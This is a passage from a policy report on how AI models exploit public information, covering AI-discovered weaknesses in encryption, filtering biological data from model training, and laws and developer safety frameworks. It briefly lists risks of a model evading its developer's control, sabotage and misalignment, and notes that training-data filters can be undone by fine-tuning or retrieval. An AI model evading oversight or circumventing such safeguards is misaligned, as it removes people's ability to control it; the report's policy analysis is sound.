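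For governments, *y*, the time needed to change encryption, is long. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change the signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. If a message sent with the old encryption just before the 2035 deadline had to stay secret for ten years, it would be safe only if nobody could break that encryption before 2045.

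The inequality simplifies by treating *z* as a single date. The first attacks would probably be so expensive that only a few governments could afford them, and those governments would start with the most valuable recordings. The time a secret needs protection, *x*, also varies, from minutes for a one-time login code to perhaps a lifetime for an informant's name.

### Anthropic's attack on lattices

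NIST's main replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a grid and a point close to one of the grid points, and an attacker has to find that grid point. ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, the standard for signatures, use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster but might also give attackers something to exploit.

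On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The same day, a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which explains that the attack exploits the repeating structure and needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

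The advance is in how slowly the attack's cost grows. For a lattice made of a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the number of steps is

*n*^(*O*(log *n*))

where *O* hides a constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the work from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹ steps. If the work doubled every time *n* grew by one, it would rise from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Cryptographers call the slower kind of growth quasi-polynomial.

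The hidden constant is so large that, by CIRG's estimate, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those are far from feasible. The two standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which increases the computation the new attack needs. NIST (2026) also assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

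CIRG still expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

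#### Whether the replacements are safer

The security technologist Bruce Schneier was surprised that the NSA was urging a quick move to post-quantum methods. Schneier (2026) points out in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that these methods are newer and less studied, so AI may be more likely to find weaknesses in them.

An attack from July 2026 gives this worry some support. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the next version it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical.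 HAWK had been open to attack by experts since 2022 and had passed two rounds of their review. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack.

HAWK was only a candidate, and no working system depended on it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, is more hopeful about the November results. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he argues that they should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because the laboratories are evidently attacking these standards and have found no better attacks. That is reasonable as long as the laboratories publish their best attacks. Hybrids make the disagreement less urgent, since a user who adds ML-KEM to an older method loses little if ML-KEM later turns out to be weak.

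### The unpublished weaknesses

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster change, and eight large technology companies backed the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

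On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reported in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use.

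None of them has named the affected algorithms or said what an attack would cost, so anything more specific is inference. Valsorda suspects that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but it accepted RSA as a temporary measure. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a much better quantum computer.

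Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, is less convinced by the list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) notes that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The new list would therefore probably look much the same with or without a new attack.

Google's response is a stronger hint. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March 2027, the Chrome browser will show a full-page warning on websites whose certificates depend on an authority with a P-256 key. Google singled out one curve and gave website operators just over three months to replace their certificates, which is disruptive. But it gave no reason beyond the general urgency, and might only be reacting to the NSA's list. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which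 makes the Firefox browser, is also dropping an elliptic-curve standard.

Schneier writes that a reliable source, unnamed, told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody could attack it in practice, so the source's claim may be compatible with the official reassurances. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says the company was briefed, first advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Shostack (2026) writes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

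Together these hints make a weakness in P-256 likely, though they are not independent, because the people involved were reading the same advisory and one another's posts. They give almost no information about whether an attack would cost a thousand dollars or more than any government could afford.

### How AI can shorten *z*

For thirty years, most estimates of *z* were forecasts about quantum computers. Those machines are large and expensive, and researchers publish many of their advances, so defenders could track their progress. A mathematical advance that yields a practical method for ordinary computers needs no new machine, so it works immediately on every recording that relies on the weakened system.

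It is also harder to tell when *z* has reached zero. Christopher Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, asks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If an intelligence agency found one of them years ago, some secrets have been exposed since then, and the AI companies' discovery only alerted defenders to that weakness.

A better model won't necessarily shorten *z* for every system. When someone asked on a post-quantum cryptography forum whether AI might break encryption, Westerbaan (2023) replied in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* that cryptographers design systems hoping that breaking them takes a minimum amount of effort, and have sometimes misjudged that effort. But some problems may have no faster solution, in which case even future AI wouldn't make a difference. Nobody has proved that the problems behind RSA or elliptic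 curves have no faster solution.

Defenders have more control over *y*. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to change their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. With *x* at 10 and *z* at 12, reducing *y* from five years to half a year would remove the exposure. Soghoian warns, however, that a rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. CIRG therefore recommends designing systems so that owners can replace one method quickly, which also shortens *y* the next time somebody finds a weakness.

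### Disclosure before and after the fix

Anthropic handled its findings differently depending on who could use them. It told HAWK's designers in June, published in late July and alerted NIST's forum the same day. It shared the lattice results with several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also told the US government. When the news came out, readers could see the attack, its proofs and an independent judgment of how serious it was.

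Publishing a practical attack on cryptography in use would be much more dangerous, because attackers could immediately apply it to working systems and recorded messages. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore told the government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Holding back the details gives defenders time to act, as it does with an unrepaired software flaw, but this repair involves much of the internet.

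Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian complains that organisations have to plan expensive upgrades based on rumours, and that the experts who know more have, as he understands it, promised not to talk. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to represent the government. The NSA has a conflict of interest when it advises on how much to reveal, because it would benefit from weaknesses in other countries' encryption.

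People also disagree about whether the research should continue. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused such work at the NSA's request. The agency reportedly also wants researchers to hold security clearances and to show it their discoveries first. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has pushed back on accounts of a requested pause.

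A pause would keep new attacks out of circulation only until someone else found them. Schneier expects that to happen in a few months, when openly available models catch up. That delay could still help organisations that are replacing P-256. But a long pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that a foreign laboratory might find and keep to itself.

Other fields could copy several parts of the process. Developers who discover that a model can exploit a kind of public data could tell whoever holds the data before releasing the model, and ask outside experts to publish an assessment. CIRG also asks laboratories to report what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. The operators of a forum or genetic database could use similar reports to decide what to protect first.

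The process worked as well as it did partly because cryptographers had a replacement ready. Because NIST had already published the replacement standards, the NSA could tell people to move to them without revealing what was wrong. There is no such replacement for a pupil's face or a research participant's genome.

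## Open biological data used to train models

Biologists usually put genetic sequences and experimental measurements into databases that anyone can download, so that other laboratories can check results and combine the data with their own. Funders have increasingly insisted on this. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), NIH in 2003 required a data-sharing plan only from researchers seeking more than $500,000, but in 2007 it extended the policy to genome-wide association studies of any budget. The agency wanted to speed up research and was also reacting to published results that nobody could reproduce.

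NIH restricted some data mainly to protect the privacy of the people in it, as when it withdrew genetic summaries in 2008. Data on viruses and bacteria didn't raise this privacy concern, and sharing it openly can save lives in an outbreak. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, as a University of Virginia researcher recounts in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026).

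### How a model learns what no dataset contains

The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released the model Evo 2 in February 2025. It learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA by repeatedly predicting the next letter in a sequence. Nobody labelled the genes or the mutations that cause disease. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model had still learned where genes begin and end, and which mutations tend to be harmful.

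To test a mutation, a researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to the sequence with and without it:

score = log *P*(mutated sequence) − log *P*(original sequence)

If Evo 2 assigns the mutated sequence a thousandth of the original's probability, the score is −3 (in base-10 logarithms). Such a mutation is probably harmful, because natural selection has removed similar changes from the organisms in the training data. For bacterial and human proteins, these scores agreed with laboratory measurements about as well as scores from the best comparable protein models. Evo 2 also accurately predicted the effects of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without being trained for that task.

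Researchers can identify which letters in a genome matter by comparing thousands of related genomes, but not from one alone, because the important letters are those that rarely change. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, conclude that even data from unregulated organisms may contribute to a worrying capability once a developer pools enough of it. A reviewer who checks each dataset separately could miss this risk and approve them all.

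### What Evo 2 could not do without viral data

Before training Evo 2, its developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. They wanted to prevent anyone from using the model to develop bioweapons, according to *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026).

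Evo 2's developers then checked what the model had failed to learn. One measure was perplexity, roughly the number of options a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the viruses excluded from its training data. Its mutation scores also did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses worked in laboratory measurements. In later tests designed to find dangerous outputs, the viral proteins it generated were "effectively random", according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

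The same model did well on bacterial and human proteins, so neither its size nor its training method was enough to give it the missing ability. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3, a protein model made by EvolutionaryScale, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. This result makes it less likely that viruses are simply harder to model.

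### Filtering text in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing some biology text from a language model's training data would keep the model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design but differed in what text the researchers had filtered out.

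The filter had two stages. First, software searched each document for terms on a list and passed any that contained fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training data. A small model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first.

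In the final phase of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the list and the small model together removed 5.0%. The small model therefore classified nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable, so a filter that relies on keywords alone discards a lot of ordinary science.

The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. This is clearer evidence than Evo 2's that an ability depends on training data, because the experiment varied the data but not the models' size. But the models were small by current standards, and the questions tested knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

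Excluding data from training delays people who train a released model further, but doesn't reliably stop them. The filtered language models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Evo 2 regained some of its missing ability after further training.

Filtering also affects only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. An agent with web search could therefore look up whatever its developer had removed, if the text was still public. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. That reply is good if the answer is in one document, but weaker if an agent has to piece it together from many, as with the personal dossiers.

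### Five levels of access

So far, developers have decided what to leave out of their training data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on Evo 2, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers are making their best guess because no expert body has said which data poses a meaningful risk. Leaving data out also does little if it is still online, because anyone can train a released model on it. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from one site alone.

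Pannu, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University and their colleagues therefore want to control access to the data itself. The journal Science published their proposal, "Biological data governance in an age of AI", on 5 February 2026. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of such controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

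The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The table follows the version in Bloomfield and colleagues' companion paper.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
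| BDL-3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Traits of human viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

A dataset's level depends on what a model could learn from it, not on how dangerous the organism is to handle. The level names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

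For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and would get back only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse health records this way. Pannu, testifying to Congress in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), argued that scientists broadly accept such limits when they protect patients' privacy.

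Training a model is harder to fit into this arrangement than calculating a statistic. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a rule that keeps the data inside may have to keep the model inside too. NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic data from volunteers, already forbids researchers from removing models trained on it. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the same rule to models trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing environments are unproven for large training runs.

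### New data and old data

The proposal would cover only data that researchers have yet to produce. Data that is already public would stay public, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer could still train a model on the viral sequences that the Evo 2 team left out of its training data.

The benefit of restricting data depends on how much models still have to learn from future data. Sequences are plentiful, but measurements of what they do are much scarcer. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an earlier paper by Pannu and others, identifies the shortage of this functional data as a current barrier to better models. Producing it takes money and expertise, while computing power and code are easier to get. If functional data is therefore the main constraint, restricting it before publication could prevent more harm than withdrawing old sequences. But the barrier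 may not last, because automated laboratories are taking over a growing share of the work, according to the same paper.

Bloomfield and colleagues say the vast majority of biological data would remain at BDL-0, but they give no percentage. The restricted share might not be tiny in virology, where BDL-1 could include new sequences from any virus that infects an animal or plant. BDL-1's conditions are light, but they would end anonymous downloading of data at that level.

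### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would write rules specific enough that two laboratories with similar data would assign it the same level. The lead scientist would choose the level before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the choice by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

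These details address complaints about earlier oversight. NIH's committees can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The proposers want a separate body because NIH also funds much of the research it oversees. The new rules would apply to everyone, including private companies, because many existing American biosafety rules bind only institutions that accept government grants.

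Congress would have to pass a law for that. Until it does, the proposers suggest that NIH write a first version for its own grantees. In December 2025, Pannu also urged Congress to advance a bill for a "Web of Biological Data", which would include graded access. The bill follows a national commission's advice to put an office in the Department of Energy in charge of storing and managing biological data.

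Rules like these could also make data more useful to the scientists who qualify for access. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across collections that don't work together. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), which covers a plan from the research organisation RAND, Guerra suggests building large new datasets for curing diseases and limiting only the parts most open to misuse.

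### Vaccines and outbreak surveillance

Critics fear that restrictions would slow research and international cooperation. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's position that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and respond to epidemics. The proposers answer that most data would stay open, that qualified researchers could use the rest, and that governments should lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

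The Virginia researcher, who admires the proposal, doubts that the outbreak exception would work in time. Much of the early laboratory work on the coronavirus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide whether to release that work without knowing how far the virus would spread. If it had waited for a pandemic declaration, vaccine developers could have lost two months.

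An automatic exception when health authorities report an unfamiliar disease would avoid that delay. But it would also open the most sensitive data during many outbreaks that turned out to be small, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. A better compromise might be to approve vaccine and surveillance laboratories before an outbreak, so that they could start work the same day without the data being released on the open web, although this would still leave out scientists nobody had thought to approve.

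Academic career incentives are a less obvious obstacle to restricting data. The same researcher, who sits on promotion committees, says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that universities took years to give credit for open-source software and would probably give little for a model released under restrictions. The comment was about a separate plan for graded access to biological AI tools, but a scientist who puts a dataset behind a login may face the same problem.

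### Copies in other countries

A foreign laboratory could publish the kind of data that an American one had to restrict. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed this objection on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, where the proposers answered that most high-level data comes from the United States, so American rules would cover much of it. Moritz Hanke, another of the proposers, argues that the global spread of open-weight biological models makes data controls more valuable, because few other controls can be applied to those models.

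Restricting access to hazardous biological data can at best delay its use in training models. Other countries can develop their own virology research, and one public copy of the data would be enough to supply every developer. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the restrictions will work in the long run only if all countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules. They expect governments to see a shared interest in this, as they did in the Human Genome Project, but that was an agreement to share data openly, which is easier to reach than an agreement to withhold it.

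### Which data matters

The National Academies had rejected broad restrictions a year before the proposal appeared. They argued in their report that researchers can't tell in advance which data points will lead a model to a dangerous prediction. A model needs much the same knowledge to recognise when a virus would be more harmful as it does to confirm that a vaccine is safe. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data to remove the first ability, and the model would lose the second as well. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, some experts doubt that excluding data would achieve much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

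Evo 2 is evidence for both sides of this argument. Leaving a whole category of viruses out of its training data weakened the model, which shows that exclusion can have an effect. But it also made the model less useful for vaccine research on those viruses, as the National Academies would have predicted.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the upper levels. The Evo 2 team excluded plain sequences, which belong in BDL-1, and the proposal leaves existing sequences of this kind open. The case for BDL-2 to BDL-4 assumes that models learn more about dangerous traits from functional measurements than from sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and note that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do. If larger models can do this generally, the levels will need revision. Bloomfield's group asks for experiments that train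 models with and without particular datasets, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text.

Pannu argues that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes without knowing when they might happen. That argument is more convincing where restrictions cause little disruption. Outside an outbreak, probably few scientists need BDL-4 data, and those affected by a mistaken restriction could still apply for access. BDL-1 restrictions would affect far more people, including those who track ordinary diseases in animals and crops. Restricting new sequences at that level would also add less protection, because so much of that kind of data is already public.

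## Laws and safety frameworks that exempt public information

The plan for grading biological data sorts it by what a model could learn from it. Most existing rules depend instead on whether information is already public, and are less strict if it is. That makes sense when the danger is that someone will learn a secret, but less sense when an attacker gives the public material to a model.

### California's exemption for public outputs

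California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

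- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from a model's output if the public could already get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

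The exemption applies only to what comes out of the model, so it makes no difference whether the input was public. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it more broadly as excluding "risks from publicly accessible information", which would cover nearly every case in which an attacker starts from public material. The table applies the exemption's wording to the cases described so far.

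| What the model produces | Already public in similar form? | Could the rest of the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The name behind a pseudonymous account | Usually not | Almost never |
| A personal dossier | The facts often are, the compilation isn't | Almost never |
| The place where a photograph was taken | Usually not | Almost never |
| A fake sexual image | No | No |
| An attack on a newly found software flaw | No | Yes, if the model acts without oversight and the damage is large enough |
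| An attack using a new weakness in encryption | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A design for a dangerous virus | No | Yes |

The exemption therefore applies to almost none of these harms, but the rest of the definition excludes the personal ones. For example, a government might use a model to unmask thousands of dissidents and then kill 100 of them. That is enough deaths to meet the definition's threshold, but the model has not helped with a listed weapon, committed a crime unsupervised or escaped anyone's control.

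Extortion is on the list, but the financial threshold is $1 billion. In the invented example near the start of this report, blackmailing a million people brought in about $5 million. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 200 million people to reach the threshold. An agent would also have to run the scheme without meaningful oversight, and a court would have to treat it all as one incident.

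The exemption could matter more for weapons. If a model assembles a method from 50 published papers, a developer could argue that all of it was already public, since the law doesn't define "substantially similar form". The reasoning in Reporters Committee, that a compilation can reveal more than its scattered parts, would count against this argument.

The exemption may also grow over time. If users post a model's answers on ordinary websites, a developer could cite those pages as a public source. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but the requirement doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

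Widening that definition to cover re-identification would require large developers to explain how they assess and limit it, which most currently don't. The change would not prohibit anything by itself. The committee called the law a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for the frameworks developers publish.

### What privacy laws count as public

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses collect about them, such as the right to have it deleted. The act doesn't count public information as personal information, so these rights don't apply to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), which would have amended the act, lists what the act already treats as public. This includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely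 distributed media. It also includes information the person shared with someone who then made it available, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience.

A business that collects someone's forum posts, court records and a cousin's holiday pictures may therefore hold no personal information under the act. But the act does protect inferences that a business uses to build a profile, and California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences from public sources. On that reading, if a business inferred from someone's public posts that they had an affair and added this to a profile, the act would protect the inference but not the posts.

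The act makes a similar distinction for faces. A photograph may count as public, but biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge does not. That would include a faceprint, the measurements software uses to recognise a face. The protection for precise locations is less useful here, because it covers only data "derived from a device". A business could argue that a location inferred from trees and rubbish bins doesn't qualify.

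One part of the act adjusts as technology improves. Data counts as deidentified only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular person or link it to them. The business must also promise not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients by contract. A set of redacted interviews might have met the first condition in 2020 and fail it now, even though the text hasn't changed. The act sets no such condition for public information, which stays exempt however much a model can do with it.

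The act binds only fairly large businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, so it wouldn't apply to a stalker or a small gang of fraudsters. The amendment would have deleted the category for information that other people make available. This could have helped people whose relatives post about them, but a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when it is public, so a company needs a legal basis for using it and must limit what it collects. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a facial recognition database from pictures on the open web.

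The GDPR's best-known exception for public information is in Article 9, which normally bars companies from processing sensitive data, such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but exempts data that the person has "manifestly made public". According to *CJEU*, by the privacy group noyb, legislators assumed that people who publish such data about themselves agree to its use.

Max Schrems tested that assumption in a case against Meta, after mentioning his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union thought he might have manifestly made that fact public, but left the question to the Austrian courts. The court ruled in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that even if he had, his statement did not allow Meta to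 process other data about his orientation from outside websites and apps. It also ruled that a company may not combine everything it has about a person for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data.

LexisNexis' *Schrems v Meta (CJEU)* (2025) recounts an earlier case in which the court decided that merely visiting a website doesn't make a person's data manifestly public. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* describes the court's reading of the exception for manifestly public data as restrictive.

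Under these rulings, a relative's post can't make a fact about someone else manifestly public, because only the person concerned can do that. In 2022 the court also held that data counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. A company that sold dossiers full of such deductions would therefore have trouble relying on the exception. But the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so it may not cover a jealous partner who keeps the dossier private, and it is unlikely to deter a blackmailer.

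### Courts that recognise harm from combining facts

Under what American courts call the mosaic theory, police can collect so many facts about someone that the collection counts as a search under the Constitution, even if no single observation would. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 2010, in a case where police had tracked a man's car by GPS for four weeks. No stranger would have seen all of his trips, although anyone on the street could have seen each one.

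The Supreme Court decided the same case in 2012, as United States v. Jones, relying mainly on the fact that police had physically attached the tracker. Justice Samuel Alito, writing separately for four justices, pointed out that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Long surveillance was difficult and expensive, so police rarely did it.

The Court went further in Carpenter v. United States (2018). The FBI had obtained phone company records showing 12,898 locations of a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, over 127 days. Under earlier rulings, people generally had no protected privacy interest in information they had given to a company, but the Court held, five to four, that police usually need a warrant for such records. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that this tracking was cheaper and easier than older methods, and that it let police look back at the movements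 of people they had not suspected at the time.

The same reasoning could apply to an agent that compiles a dossier for $16, but most people choose what to post, and the justices stressed that people can hardly avoid leaving location records when they carry a phone. They also called their decision narrow and did not question the use of ordinary tools such as security cameras. The constitutional protection restrains only the government, so an employer or a former partner can compile the same dossier without a warrant.

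Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected more generally in 2012 that if each observation is lawful, judges need a rule for when the collection becomes a search, and that it is hard to say how many days or which kinds of data should count. Such a rule would be even harder to write for web research, because ten facts that identify a home or an affair may reveal more than a thousand facts about someone's taste in films.

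The comparable European decision is Google Spain (2014). In 1998, a Spanish newspaper had printed two notices about the sale of Mario Costeja González's property to pay social security debts. More than a decade later, a search for his name still led to them. The Court of Justice held that Google could have to remove the links from searches for his name, even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the pages online. It reasoned that a search engine gives anyone a structured overview of a person, made of facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect.

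The court therefore treated making information easier to find as a separate act from publishing it, with its own obligations. This approach fits the way models cause harm better than a rule based on whether the facts are public. But the remedy covers only searches for the person's name. An agent can still find and read the notice by going through the newspaper's archive or searching for a description of the property. The right also does not apply when the public has a strong interest in the information, for instance because the person holds public office.

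### Which risks laboratories track

Developers have written their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 such frameworks, including version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic says its separate framework for complying with SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The last row of this table is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

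| Framework | Risks with thresholds or a required assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
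| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

None of them sets a threshold for re-identification, geolocation or image abuse. The Code could still cover these harms, because it also requires developers to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and EU law counts data protection as a fundamental right. A developer's framework archived by METR (2025) likewise has four main categories and a search for others. Regulators therefore have a basis for asking about mass re-identification, but a developer can decide that the risk isn't large enough to qualify.

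Anthropic says its policy is meant to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, while its usage policy and research on societal effects address other concerns. Its tests reflect this division. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes separate tests of how much the model can do in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Its table of contents lists no such tests for re-identifying people, compiling dossiers or finding where a photograph was taken, though it does list general tests of web research, which draw on many of the same skills.

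Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking and surveillance, but better in those about biological weapons. Anthropic therefore does test how its models respond to people who want to track someone, but a test of refusals doesn't measure how much harm follows when the model fails to refuse. A stalker could do much more harm with a model that finds nine addresses in ten than with a model that finds one in ten.

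Image abuse is a smaller concern for these models because they produce only text, though they could write code that runs an image generator. Anthropic deliberately allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, although the company blocks other cyber tasks that it considers riskier.

OpenAI has already tested for one of these harms. When it released GPT-4V in 2023, an early model that could interpret pictures, it measured how well the model identified the city shown in a photograph and noted the danger to people who don't want to be found.

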